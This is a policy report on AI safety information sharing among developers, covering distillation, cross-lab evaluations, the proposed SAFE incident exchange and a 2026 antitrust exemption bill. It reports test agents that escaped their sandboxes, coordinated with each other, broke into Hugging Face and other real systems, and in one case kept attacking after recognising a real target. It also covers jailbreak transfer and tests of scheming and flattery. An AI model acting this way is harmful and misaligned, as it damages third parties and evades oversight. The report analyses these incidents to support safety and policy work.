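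Meserole told the subcommittee that American models had once been 12 to 18 months ahead of foreign ones, and that distillation had helped cut the lead to 4 to 6 months. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, has said that the Chinese company Moonshot AI distilled Anthropic's Fable model to develop Kimi K3, according to Just Security.

Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported in April, citing people familiar with the matter, that the three companies had begun sharing information through the Forum to detect attempts to copy their models. A policy brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, described a plan to report Chinese copying publicly as well (FDD, 2026). It called the effort a strong first step but argued that more sharing would require greater government involvement. The companies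 were still unsure what antitrust law allowed them to share, according to a summary of Bloomberg's report by ICLE, a research centre for law and economics.

Two months later, in oral testimony quoted by Just Security, Meserole said the members had taken "a fairly conservative approach under antitrust law" even when discussing how to identify distillation. He added that, because of antitrust concerns, they "have not had a conversation about how to counter it".

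An example shows why lawyers might separate the two. Suppose a foreign laboratory opens 300 accounts at each of three American companies and uses them to collect answers for training. To each company, the accounts may look like busy customers. One company notices that its 300 accounts send almost identical prompts at the same hours. If it shares that pattern with the other two, each can search for it and find the 300 accounts on its own service. The Center for a New American Security, another think tank, has suggested sharing this kind of data, including network origins, patterns of behaviour and hashed prompts.

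To counter the laboratory, the companies might also want to agree to refuse the same customers, demand the same proof of identity or restrict early access to their new models. Acting alone wouldn't work well, because the laboratory could move to whichever company had the loosest rules. But an agreement among competitors about whom to serve, and on what terms, is much closer to what antitrust law forbids than a warning about suspicious accounts is. The Forum's nine permitted uses let each company improve its own defences, but they don't cover joint decisions about customers.

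This distinction also reconciles Bloomberg's report with the Just Security article, which said in August that US companies were not collaborating to stop distillation. The companies could have been helping each other detect it while deciding separately how to respond.

Meserole's testimony is the best evidence that legal doubt, and not only commercial interest, discourages sharing. Copying costs all three companies money, and admitting that someone tried to copy a model is not very embarrassing. If commercial interest were the only obstacle, the members should have discussed countermeasures freely, but they did not, even though they compete no more fiercely on this subject than on others.

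The evidence has limits. Companies that want an antitrust exemption have a reason to emphasise the harm caused by not having one, and the Just Security article came from people who had worked on a proposal for such a law. The members also began sharing information to detect distillation before the law changed, so legal doubt slowed this sharing but did not stop it. It did stop them from discussing joint action, which is legally riskier than a warning. The case is little guide to how a developer would act if its own agent escaped, because that developer would have commercial reasons to stay quiet.

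Meserole asked the government to clarify what companies may share under antitrust and export-control law, and when the public could obtain information that companies volunteer to it. In a footnote to his written testimony, Meserole (2026) said guidance on distillation would be especially valuable. Export controls matter because detailed information about a powerful model or a method of attack may count as technology that a company can't freely send to foreign nationals.

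Meserole advised Congress to strengthen existing channels instead of creating new institutions, because trust takes time to build. The argument is reasonable, but it favours the Forum over newer proposals such as SAFE, and a channel with six members can't yet reach most of the industry.

### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models

In summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's models and published the results. They tested only models that were already publicly available. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 through Anthropic's public API, the interface that lets customers' programs send requests to a model. Both companies relaxed some external filters that would have interfered with the tests.

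Both Claude models and OpenAI's o3 scored perfectly on a test of whether a user could trick them into revealing a password. The Claude models resisted jailbreaks less well than o3 and o4-mini. On questions designed to provoke false statements, they refused to answer up to 70 per cent of the time, which avoided many errors but made them less useful. o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 did best overall on tests of scheming, in which a model might deceive people to pursue a goal.

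Some individual failures were more informative than the scores. In one test, Opus 4 recognised that a user was trying to extract a password and decided not to reveal it, but then included the password in its explanation of what it was going to do. This could show Anthropic's engineers that training the model to recognise an attack was not enough.

Anthropic tested OpenAI's models for flattery, willingness to help with misuse and attempts to preserve themselves, among other things. According to Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems*, Anthropic was concerned about possible misuse of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and found some excessive flattery in every OpenAI model it tested except o3. OpenAI said the findings mostly matched problems it was already working on. It found Anthropic's less conventional scenarios useful because they covered situations that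 its own tests did not.

The exercise also gave some evidence on how well red-team findings transfer between companies. In one test, OpenAI replayed to Claude a series of messages that people had devised to make particular OpenAI models ignore their instructions. Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 resisted these attacks better than o3 did, which OpenAI expected because the testers had designed them for its own models. But repeated pressure from the user could still make both Claude models break their instructions. A developer that receives a rival's attack should therefore adapt it to its own model before concluding that the model is safe.

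Comparing results was harder. OpenAI warned that the two companies did not know each other's models as well as their own and that small differences in method could affect the scores. In one jailbreak test, Claude's results matched o3's only after OpenAI allowed for the automatic grader's mistakes. OpenAI concluded that more standardized testing tools would make future rounds easier, and suggested that independent bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute could help provide them. A standard contract could require both sides to use such tools, which would make it harder for a company to blame a bad result on differences in method.

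Felstead (2026) suggested in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* that fear of antitrust scrutiny may explain why the companies tested only released models. Commercial secrecy would explain it just as well, because access to an unreleased model would show a competitor what the company was about to sell and perhaps when. Any paying customer could already have looked for weaknesses in the released models. OpenAI had also launched GPT-5 earlier in August, so when it published the results it could say that its newest model had already improved on several of the problems.

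The exercise shows that two direct competitors can exchange and even publish unflattering safety findings without an antitrust exemption, but not whether they would do the same before a model's release, when a warning could still prevent harm.

### Terms of service that restrict rivals

The two companies were also in a dispute that month over Anthropic's terms of service, which bar customers from using Claude to build competing products. On 1 August 2025 Anthropic announced that it had withdrawn OpenAI's access to the Claude API for breaking its terms (Crouse, 2025, *Claude API Controversy*). Anthropic had found that OpenAI's engineers were using its programming tool, Claude Code, while testing GPT-5. OpenAI replied that AI companies normally use such access to compare models and improve safety.

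The dispute illustrates a practical problem with testing a rival's model. An engineer sends the model thousands of prompts and records the answers, which the engineer's company could use to find safety flaws, compare the model with its own product or train a competing model (distillation). Someone monitoring the API might not be able to tell which purpose the prompts serve. Banning competitors from using the answers would prevent useful safety tests, but allowing any test that someone calls safety research would make distillation easier.

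Written permission could solve much of this. It could name the models and accounts the testers will use, limit the number of requests, ban training on the answers, and require the testers to delete them afterwards. The model's owner can grant this permission itself, so legal uncertainty is not the main obstacle. The owner's decision depends on whether it trusts the competitor and expects to learn something in return.

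### The safety talks of September 2026

On 15 September 2026, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's global policy chief, told reporters in Washington that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks. He said OpenAI saw no need for an antitrust waiver and cited airlines as an example of rivals that help each other on safety (Claims Journal, *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety*, 2026). Anthropic and Google DeepMind did not immediately comment.

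Lehane spoke three days after Dario Amodei had called for a narrow waiver for safety conversations, so two companies in the same talks publicly disagreed about what the law required. Miller's view that existing law leaves developers room for joint safety work is closer to OpenAI's position. But Lehane gave few details. Discussing a shared list of jailbreaks would carry little legal risk, but discussing delays to new models could carry a great deal. Within days, subscribers sued over an alleged agreement to delay new models.

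Some critics think the companies want legal protection for commercial reasons. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the request for an exemption a ruse and proposed another way of structuring safety talks. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported that the Trump administration dismissed the request as an attempt to keep out competitors. The request Law360 described was for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. The criticism is much weaker against a rule that would protect only warnings about attacks and accidents, because sharing such warnings helps competitors stay in the market.

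The talks suggest that legal doubt does not stop senior executives who have decided to cooperate. They have their best lawyers to call on, and by September public alarm about AI had given them a strong commercial and political reason to be seen working together. A researcher with a new jailbreak has neither those lawyers nor that incentive. Just Security reported that employees at leading developers often say in private that company lawyers' antitrust concerns are a central reason they don't collaborate more. It added that busy researchers may not ask for permission if they expect a long legal review. A contract that the company has already signed could be enough to get these researchers to share, provided that it covers what they want to share.

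## The 2026 escapes from test environments and the proposed SAFE exchange

In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each discovered that models they were testing had broken into other organisations' computer systems. Both companies had signed the Frontier Model Forum's agreement, but other developers learned of the incidents from public blog posts. Two weeks after the first post, a much larger group of companies proposed the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) for such cases.

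### How the models reached real systems

To measure how well several models could find and exploit software weaknesses, OpenAI tested them on isolated virtual computers with some safeguards switched off. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that agents stuck on very hard tasks found a way onto the internet, left messages for one another and searched outside services for the answers. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems and obtained some private data. They also attacked OpenAI's network. Axios's *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents gained administrator-level access to part of OpenAI's cloud infrastructure.

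Anthropic's incidents had a simpler cause. Anthropic told Claude in its prompts that it had no internet access, but Claude did have access because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that supplied the test environment. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), three Claude models then attacked three real organisations while trying to complete fictional exercises. In the most serious case, Opus 4.7 got into a database holding several hundred rows of real data. It continued its attack after recognising that the target was real, while the newest of the three models stopped.

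Other evaluators had similar incidents. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, ran one cybersecurity test 122 times, and in 10 of those runs agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In a separate test that Irregular ran, an OpenAI model attacked a real website because the fictional target had the same name, according to the software company Hexnode. One of Anthropic's incidents began with the same coincidence.

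### Who knew, and when

The companies' own accounts, including OpenAI's technical report, give this sequence for 2026:

| Date | What happened | Who learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| April | The earliest of Anthropic's incidents | Nobody noticed |
| Late May | OpenAI's agents exchanged messages and reached the internet | One internal team |
| 27 June | A security alert led OpenAI's staff to agents in a test | On-call staff, who advised that the test did not have to stop |
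| 5–6 July | OpenAI found that agents had taken over an internal software service | The software's vendor, through a private report |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced a break-in by an unidentified AI agent | The public; Hugging Face also told law enforcement |
| 20 July | OpenAI connected its own agents to the break-in | Hugging Face, directly |
| 21 July | OpenAI published its involvement | The public |
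| 23–24 July | Anthropic searched its records and found three incidents | Anthropic's staff |
| 27 July | Anthropic contacted those affected | Irregular and two of the three organisations |
| 30 July | Anthropic published its account | The public |

OpenAI discovered its role partly by accident. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reconstructs the contacts between OpenAI and Hugging Face from a talk by OpenAI. On 16 July OpenAI saw Hugging Face's announcement and asked whether it was affected. Four days later it asked Hugging Face to cancel exposed login credentials that it had found in its own investigation. Hugging Face had already cancelled them because the attacker had used them.

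Until then, Hugging Face had been investigating an attack without knowing whose model was behind it. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes analysing more than 17,000 recorded events. The company first tried commercial AI models, but their safety filters blocked the requests for containing real attack commands, so it had to use an open model on its own computers.

The public accounts differed greatly in how much detail they gave. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) compared the victim's 23-page report with the short update OpenAI had published by late July. OpenAI published its full technical report on 26 August, 37 days after it identified its own models as the cause.

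### What an earlier warning could have changed

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to begin its own review two days later. Anthropic checked 141,006 test runs and had identified all three incidents by the next day. If OpenAI had warned other developers on 6 July, when it wrote to the software vendor, Anthropic could have started about two weeks sooner. It would have been enough to advise developers to check whether agents under test could reach the internet, without describing the weakness or the unreleased model.

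An even earlier warning could have helped Hugging Face. In May, agents in a separate OpenAI research run had used login tokens that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed online. OpenAI has no evidence that this was connected to the July attack. But if OpenAI had noticed and told Hugging Face, the site could have looked for other exposed tokens. On 10 July, the agents in the later attack found 14 in a public dataset, and they later used such tokens in the break-in. Cancelling the tokens might only have slowed the agents, which also exploited weaknesses in Hugging Face's software.

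A better channel might also have helped OpenAI. Its agents were still moving through its networks on 16 July, and they gained administrator access to a research cluster three days later. If Hugging Face had been able to send other companies a list of the stolen credentials in a protected form, OpenAI could have searched its records for a match and perhaps stopped the agents sooner.

However, an exchange can't pass on a warning that nobody has recognised. Anthropic missed its first incident for about three months, and the two victims it reached hadn't noticed either. In late May, one OpenAI team saw agents exchange messages and reach the internet, but the leaders who handled the July response did not understand the significance of the messages.

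Better monitoring inside the companies would have helped more than a contract at that stage. OpenAI found that its system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in, but the system was not running on these tests. The company now requires such monitoring for its more capable models whenever they use tools in training or testing. It expects staff to pause the activity after the most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

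### What SAFE would require

The Open Secure AI Alliance launched on 27 July, six days after OpenAI's disclosure. On 4 August the Linux Foundation published the alliance's draft for comment. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) lists Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia and Red Hat among the contributors, one of which had been a victim a month earlier.

According to Axios, the events that members would have to report include an AI system entering or exploiting someone else's system without permission, breaching confidential information, or continuing to probe a live target after its operator suspects that it has no authorisation. Members would also have to report certain near misses. A company would have to report an incident even if it had believed its test was only a simulation, so Anthropic's three incidents would count.

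Listing specific events avoids some arguments about definitions. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found no consensus definition of an AI incident as of July 2025. SAFE's list would also cover some events that the law doesn't, since a California official thought the Hugging Face break-in fell below the state's reporting threshold.

The draft sets a deadline for each kind of notice:

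| Deadline | What the member would do |
|---|---|
| As soon as possible | Tell the affected organisations |
| 72 hours | Tell customers about a credible exposure of data |
| 4 business days | Send SAFE an initial confidential report |
| 30 days | Publish a preliminary factual report, where appropriate |
| 90 days | Give an update on repairs |

The 30-day deadline is "subject to security, legal and investigative constraints", as quoted in Cybersecurity Dive. Some delay is reasonable while a weakness remains unfixed, but a company could use the legal exception to postpone an embarrassing report for a long time.

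Members would also have to keep the evidence, including the agent's prompts, the record of its actions, and its permissions and credentials. Justin Boitano, a vice president at Nvidia, told Axios that SAFE follows NASA's aviation reporting system and compared the software that controls an agent to a flight recorder. The comparison is useful because investigators can't reliably work out what an agent did from its final answer. TinyFish's *What the evidence list actually defines* warns that a list of required evidence can determine which events an institution recognises, so a company with poor logs might appear to have fewer incidents.

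SAFE would analyse the reports for recurring failures and publish advice on preventing them. The advice could include tests, detection rules and recommended settings that other companies can use directly. For example, after several reports of test environments with accidental internet access, SAFE could publish a test that checks for an open connection before each run. Such specific help could give members a practical reason to contribute.

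The draft recommends that representatives of different parts of the industry govern the exchange independently, so that no single vendor controls the findings. Government agencies could take part as observers, without control.

### When the four days begin

After OpenAI and Anthropic understood what had happened, they acted quickly even without SAFE. OpenAI disclosed its involvement one day after making the connection. Anthropic found its incidents on a Friday, contacted those affected on Monday and disclosed the incidents publicly on Thursday, the fourth business day. But waiting over a weekend to tell victims might not meet the requirement to tell them as soon as possible.

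The longer delays came before either company understood what had happened. The value of SAFE's four-day deadline therefore depends on what starts the clock. Applying it to four moments in the OpenAI case gives very different results:

| Possible start | Report due | Compared with the break-in on 11 July |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May, when a team saw agents online | 1 June | 40 days before |
| 27 June, when staff traced an alert to a test | 2 July | 9 days before |
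| 5 July, when staff found a compromised internal service | 9 July | 2 days before |
| 20 July, when OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in | 24 July | 13 days after |

Even a report on 9 July would have left SAFE only two days to analyse it and warn others. Reporting on one of the earlier dates would have left more time, but OpenAI did not yet know that its agents had entered another organisation's system. It would have had to report the earlier events as near misses, the category in which a company has the most discretion to decide that nothing important happened.

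Starting the reporting deadline whenever an agent gets around a restriction would produce earlier warnings, but also many trivial ones. OpenAI says most of the shortcuts its models take are simple, such as finding an answer on a public website. A better trigger for a near-miss report might be unauthorised internet access or control of a shared system, even if no one has yet established harm. Staff could recognise these events without first working out why the model behaved that way.

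### What the draft leaves to existing law

SAFE has no formal safe harbour for companies that volunteer damaging information. Under the draft, "regulators and affected parties retain their legal rights", according to TinyFish's *Flight recorders without immunity*. TinyFish argues that plaintiffs can use discovery to demand the evidence a company keeps for SAFE, and that companies will act accordingly. By contrast, US airline employees who report to NASA get some protection from penalties.

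The objection is strongest for near misses. After a serious break-in, a company will often expect a lawsuit and already have a legal duty to preserve the relevant records. After a near miss, it may have no such duty, so SAFE could require it to keep evidence it would otherwise have deleted. But someone harmed later might need those records.

The promise of confidentiality also needs more detail. TinyFish points out that SAFE has no independent organisation to hold the data, a role NASA and MITRE play in aviation. A member would want to know which SAFE staff could read its report, whether the other drafters could see it and what would happen after a leak.

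The Linux Foundation says SAFE respects existing legal, contractual and regulatory obligations, so a developer must still get a customer's permission before reporting data that their contract keeps confidential. The foundation presents the draft as a basis for discussion rather than a finished specification, so company lawyers do not yet have a standard contract to approve.

The foundation's announcement does not mention antitrust. That omission may matter less for SAFE than for an exchange of jailbreaks, because many of SAFE's reports would concern break-ins, and the 2015 cyber Act probably covers the network addresses and methods an agent used. The Act less clearly covers an explanation of how training made the agent so persistent, although another developer might find that explanation more useful.

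### The companies outside the alliance

The alliance grew from roughly two dozen members to more than 120 in about a week, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had not joined when the draft appeared, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026). Julien Soriano, a security executive at Nvidia, told Axios that there had been "very little pushback" and that companies wanted to share, though his impression came from a group that did not include the two developers with the best-known incidents to report.

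Those developers may have commercial reasons to hesitate. The Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* presents open models as a foundation of secure AI, while OpenAI and Anthropic mainly sell access to closed ones. Several of the drafters sell security products or support open models, so a detailed record of closed models' failures could benefit them commercially. Independent governance would reduce this concern if it kept members' sales and product teams from seeing the reports.

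OpenAI has also joined more than 130 companies in calling for a coordinated response to security threats from AI, according to Telecompaper's *OpenAI signs up 130+ partners for call for action on AI security*. Signing such a call does not commit a company to report its own incidents.

In early September, the alliance's website still listed SAFE as a current request for comments. By early December, there was no public sign that the alliance had adopted a final text or begun accepting reports, or that OpenAI or Anthropic had joined. Four months is not long for a proposal of this size, since the Forum's six members took a year to draft their agreement.

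### Wide membership or a small group

OpenAI and Anthropic were already part of the Forum's voluntary agreement in July, but Anthropic says OpenAI's public post prompted its review. The two companies may have exchanged private warnings that neither has mentioned. Still, this case provides no evidence that the Forum's channel shared information faster than the public post did, and the agreement's published categories don't clearly cover incidents of this kind.

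Hugging Face, Irregular and the software vendor were not members of the Forum. SAFE's wider membership would suit such cases better, because an agent can attack any organisation connected to the internet and a developer can't know in advance which ones it will need to warn.

Sharing an unpatched weakness with a large group is risky, though, because any of 120 members might leak it. OpenAI was right to report the weakness privately to the vendor, which could fix it. It could have sent everyone else a general warning about agents reaching the internet. SAFE's draft allows for this by separating notices to affected organisations from confidential reports and published advice.

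Under the Forum's voluntary approach, a company's lawyer can keep asking for more facts until a warning is no longer useful. SAFE's fixed deadlines would also limit this delay, because members would agree in advance to report by a certain day. But no company has to join SAFE, and those with many incidents have the most reason to avoid a strict deadline.

The Forum is also right to be concerned that early reports can be unreliable. OpenAI (2026) first described the more capable model in the break-in as "pre-release", then clarified a week later that it was a research prototype never intended for release. SAFE deals with this by asking for an initial report and a fuller one later. Members would need assurance that an honest correction would not count as a breach.

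Developers could use the Forum to share sensitive details and SAFE to distribute general warnings. Amazon and Microsoft belong to the Forum and have also contributed security tools to the alliance, as SecurityWeek's *Cybersecurity Alliance Drafts SAFE Guidelines for Sharing AI Incident Data* reports. But they could pass a warning from one group to the other only if the Forum's agreement allowed it.

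## Antitrust law and the 2026 bill to protect safety sharing

The Frontier Model Forum and SAFE bring together competing companies, so antitrust law applies to what those companies tell each other. The main US rule is section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, which bans contracts and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". Courts read it as banning only unreasonable restraints. Under the per se rule, they condemn some agreements, such as price-fixing, without examining their effects. They judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, weighing their harms and benefits to competition.

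The Justice Department, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and state attorneys general can all enforce antitrust law, but private businesses and individuals bring most of the lawsuits, according to an FTC statement that Felstead cites. A private plaintiff who wins receives three times the proven loss, so $10 million of harm costs the defendants $30 million plus the plaintiff's legal fees. Federal officials can promise not to sue, but states and private plaintiffs still could.

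### How courts judge an exchange of information

The leading cases are about prices and pay. In the Container Corporation case of 1969, makers of cardboard boxes in the south-eastern United States asked one another for the last price they had quoted to a particular customer. They had not agreed what to charge, but each answered because it expected the same help in return. The Supreme Court held that this violated antitrust law. The 18 companies supplied about 90 per cent of the boxes shipped from the region, the boxes were nearly identical, and buyers chose on price. A seller who knew a rival's quote therefore tended to match it instead of undercutting it.

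Nine years later the Court decided the Gypsum case, in which plasterboard makers had phoned each other to check prices. The Court said that exchanging information doesn't always harm competition and can make a market work better. Courts therefore judge the exchange itself under the rule of reason, looking mainly at the industry's structure and the nature of the information. If the exchange is evidence of a secret agreement to fix prices, the per se rule still applies to that agreement.

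In 2001 a federal appeals court set out more detailed questions in Todd v. Exxon. An employee alleged that 14 oil companies had kept salaries down by sharing details of what they paid. The court let her case proceed, even though she was challenging the exchange itself rather than a separate agreement to fix pay. It asked whether the information was current or old, whether it identified particular companies, and whether the public could see it. The court also held the companies' alleged meetings to discuss the figures against them.

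AI developers resemble the box makers in that only a few companies build the most advanced models. But the developers' products are not identical, and they publish many of their prices. They compete heavily on what their newest models can do and when they will be released, so an unannounced capability or release date may matter as much in this market as a private price quote did in the market for boxes.

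### Safety as a defence

In 1978 the Supreme Court also limited how far companies can use safety to justify restricting competition. The National Society of Professional Engineers had banned its members from discussing fees until a client had chosen an engineer. It argued that competitive bidding would produce cheap, dangerous work. The Court called this argument "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead (2026) concludes in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that courts are unlikely to accept that competition is too dangerous for a particular industry.

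The ruling is a much bigger problem for an agreement to slow down than for an exchange of warnings. Developers that agree to hold back their models because the race is dangerous are making nearly the same argument as the engineers. If they only share warnings about attacks, they can keep competing as hard as before, and each can use the warnings to improve its product. A court can count that improvement as a benefit to competition without deciding whether safety matters more than competition.

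*Antitrust-compliant AI industry self-regulation* considers how to justify stronger restrictions. It suggests that a professional body like the American Medical Association could forbid its members to build unsafe AI. Some Supreme Court opinions support judging such a rule under the rule of reason if it doesn't directly affect prices or output and it corrects a market failure, such as customers' inability to judge quality. The paper calls this argument plausible but doesn't claim that the rule would survive a challenge.

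Courts have reason to be suspicious of safety rules written by competitors. In a 1982 case, the Supreme Court held an engineering society liable after people connected with one manufacturer used the society's safety committee to suggest that a rival's boiler control was dangerous. Members of an AI incident exchange could similarly use it to discredit a smaller competitor.

### An attack, a test result and a release date

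The questions from these cases give very different answers for three things an AI developer might send to a rival:

| | Working attack | Test results for an unreleased model | Planned release date |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the rival learns about the sender's plans | Almost nothing | How capable the next model is | When the next model will arrive |
| Usually public? | Sometimes | No | No |
| Use to the rival's safety engineers | High | Depends on the detail | Very little |
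| Antitrust risk | Low | Moderate, but lower without scores and dates | High |

Suppose company A sends company B a prompt that makes both companies' models explain how to grow a dangerous pathogen. Under the rule of reason, a plaintiff would first have to show that the message harmed competition. If the plaintiff did, the companies could reply that the message helped them improve their products. The plaintiff would then have to show that they could have made the same improvement with less harm to competition. The case should fail at the first step, because knowing the prompt gives B no reason to charge more or release less.

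Test results are harder to judge. If A tells B that its next model completes 80 per cent of a difficult hacking test, compared with 30 per cent for its current model, B learns that A is about to make a large advance. B might speed up its own work or stop competing for some customers. A could instead explain which safeguard failed during the test and leave out the score. B's engineers would still get most of what they need. If they need the score, an outside evaluator could compare the two companies' results without showing either company the other's.

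A planned release date has all the features that worried the court in Todd, because it is current, specific and secret. If B knows that A won't release its model before June, B can delay its own without fear of losing customers to A. Sending the date is not automatically illegal, but if both companies then wait until June, a court may infer that they agreed to do so. Agreements between competitors to restrict output normally fall under the per se rule.

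Developers sometimes need to share dates for safety reasons. Developer A might tell developer B that it will publish an attack on 1 March, so that B has time to fix its model. This creates little antitrust risk as long as the date concerns the attack and A doesn't connect it to a product launch.

### The withdrawn guidelines

In 2000, the Justice Department and the FTC published general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which company lawyers could consult until the agencies withdrew them in December 2024. The agencies said the guidelines relied on outdated policy statements and did not reflect later developments in the law. Felstead notes that Andrew Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner and now its chairman, voted against the withdrawal.

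The guidelines had included "safety zones" for collaborations that the agencies would not normally challenge. One covered companies with a combined market share of no more than 20 per cent. Another covered research if at least three other independent groups could do comparable work. The leading AI developers would have had trouble qualifying for the first, and a group that included nearly all of them might not have qualified for the second. When the agencies withdrew the guidelines, these developers therefore lost a familiar method of analysis more than a guarantee of protection.

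In 2026 the two agencies opened a joint inquiry on replacing the guidelines. Several groups, including the research organisation RAND and the Competitive Enterprise Institute, which favours less regulation, asked them to address AI safety. The Trump administration had promised in April to help companies coordinate against distillation. But the agencies had issued no guidance on AI security when Just Security published its article in August, and antitrust specialists were still asking for some in November. No replacement for the general guidelines seems to have appeared by early December.

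### The rules in the European Union

Leading developers also sell their models in the European Union, where Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans agreements and "concerted practices" that restrict competition. A concerted practice can involve less than an agreement, and in a 2009 case about Dutch mobile phone companies, the EU's highest court held that a single meeting could be enough. It also held that if a company stays in the market, courts may presume it uses what it learned from a competitor unless it proves otherwise.

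Under the European Commission's 2023 guidelines, a company can break the law by accepting a rival's secret plans, even if it sends nothing in return. An AI developer that receives a rival's release date by mistake should therefore object promptly and keep the message away from its product staff.

The EU automatically exempts some joint research from its competition rules, generally where competitors have a combined market share of no more than 25 per cent. Companies can justify other agreements by showing, among other things, that customers receive a fair share of the benefits. A warning about an attack should be lawful under both EU and US law. But an exemption passed by Congress would not protect a developer from the European Commission, so a contract for international use has to satisfy both US and EU law.

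### What the 2026 bill would protect

On 23 July 2026 Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced an antitrust exemption for sharing information about serious AI risks. The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* follows the model of the 2015 cyber Act. It covers six risks:

| Covered risk | Example of what a developer could share |
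|---|---|
| China, Russia, North Korea or Iran steals, distils, weaponises or develops AI in a way that significantly threatens national security | Patterns in accounts that are copying a model's answers |
| AI substantially helps someone make or use a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapon | A jailbreak that produces instructions for growing a pathogen |
| AI disrupts critical infrastructure, or makes its operators lose control, with a significant effect on security or national public health | A fault that could let an agent shut down a city's water supply |
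| AI substantially reduces people's ability to monitor, contain or switch it off | An account of how an agent escaped from a test |
| AI improves AI autonomously in a way that creates a substantial risk of any of the above | Evidence that a model secretly changed its successor's training |
| AI is vulnerable to unauthorised access that creates a substantial risk of any of the above, or that benefits one of the four countries | A backdoor hidden in training data |

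The bill defines each risk by what an AI system could do, so companies could share near misses and red-team findings as well as incidents that caused harm. They could also lend each other staff, software and equipment. The exemption would apply to small and large developers, and would cover state antitrust laws to the extent that they are consistent with federal law. Senator Adam Schiff's office says in *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026) that companies could share through bodies such as the Frontier Model Forum.

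The companies would have to act in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of dealing with a covered risk. The bill's definition of that phrase allows an insubstantial part of an action to have another purpose. If a 40-page report on an escaped agent included one careless sentence about a launch, the companies could argue that the sentence was insubstantial. But the bill would not protect price-fixing, boycotts, agreements to divide up markets or exchanges of price or cost information.

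A recipient would be exempt only if it used the information for security and had reasonable internal controls to limit other uses. For example, it might store reports where only its safety team could open them. A company that let its sales staff read the reports could lose the exemption even if the staff never used them.

If someone sued, the companies would also have the burden of proving that they more likely than not acted in good faith and for the exclusive purpose. A company that failed would lose the exemption, but the plaintiff would still have to prove that the company had violated antitrust law.

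Private plaintiffs could still sue over anything the exemption did not cover. Since a company's purpose and good faith are questions of fact, some cases would probably reach discovery before a judge decided whether the exemption applied. The 2015 cyber Act requires courts to promptly dismiss certain lawsuits over sharing, but the 2026 bill has no similar requirement. Even so, the bill would give company lawyers a much clearer answer on antitrust than they have now.

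The Attorney General could ask a court to stop conduct that violates antitrust law. If the companies had proved their good faith, the Attorney General could still do so, but would have to show that their actions would probably increase the covered risks overall. For instance, companies might agree to delay a model that hospitals needed for finding weaknesses in their computer systems.

### Joint delays under the bill

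Besides protecting information sharing, the bill would let companies agree to delay or limit the development, testing or release of AI. They would first have to send the head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division a written notice describing the risk and the proposed restriction. The department would have to keep the notice out of public-records releases and could use it only when seeking an injunction.

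The companies would not need to get approval or wait for a reply, and the bill sets no maximum length for a joint delay. Its explicit list of forbidden conduct, such as boycotts and dividing up markets, applies only to the section on sharing information. Joint delays would still have to be solely for security, but Congress could reduce the risk of abuse by applying the list to them too and setting a time limit.

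### Incidents outside the bill

Many harmful incidents would not qualify. None of the six categories clearly covers a chatbot that encourages a vulnerable user to hurt themselves, a hiring tool that rejects qualified women, or a criminal who uses a model to write romance scams. An agent that deletes one clinic's appointment records would probably not qualify either, unless it could cause a much wider failure.

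The July break-in at Hugging Face would be easier to include, because OpenAI's agents got around the limits of their test environment. Anthropic's incidents are less clear, because its models had internet access through human error and did not have to defeat a barrier to get online. The companies might argue that the attacks that followed fell under the offensive cyber weapons category or the loss of control category, but a cautious lawyer might want more certainty.

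The bill would also not cover distillation by an ordinary American or European competitor unless the distillation created one of the other risks. This restriction is sensible because a wider exemption could help established developers work together against a new rival.

Courts would still judge the sharing of incidents outside the six categories under existing law, which probably allows most such exchanges. But a lawyer might treat the list as the limit of what is safe to share and stop engineers from sharing things they share today. Congress could prevent this by adding a sentence stating that the exemption implies nothing about whether other exchanges are legal.

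The bill also deals only with antitrust. It would not stop injured people from suing a developer for negligence, keep incident reports out of discovery or override privacy law. It has an advantage over the 2015 cyber Act in that it has no expiry date. But it relies on two definitions in that Act, and copying them into the bill would avoid confusion if the Act lapsed again.

### Progress in Congress

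The bill has support from both parties. Representatives Bob Latta and George Whitesides led the House version, and seven other members cosponsored it. *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (2026), from Senator Jim Banks's office, quotes supporters including Google and Gail Slater, a former head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division. Slater acknowledged that sharing between rivals can harm competition but thought the bill did enough to limit that risk.

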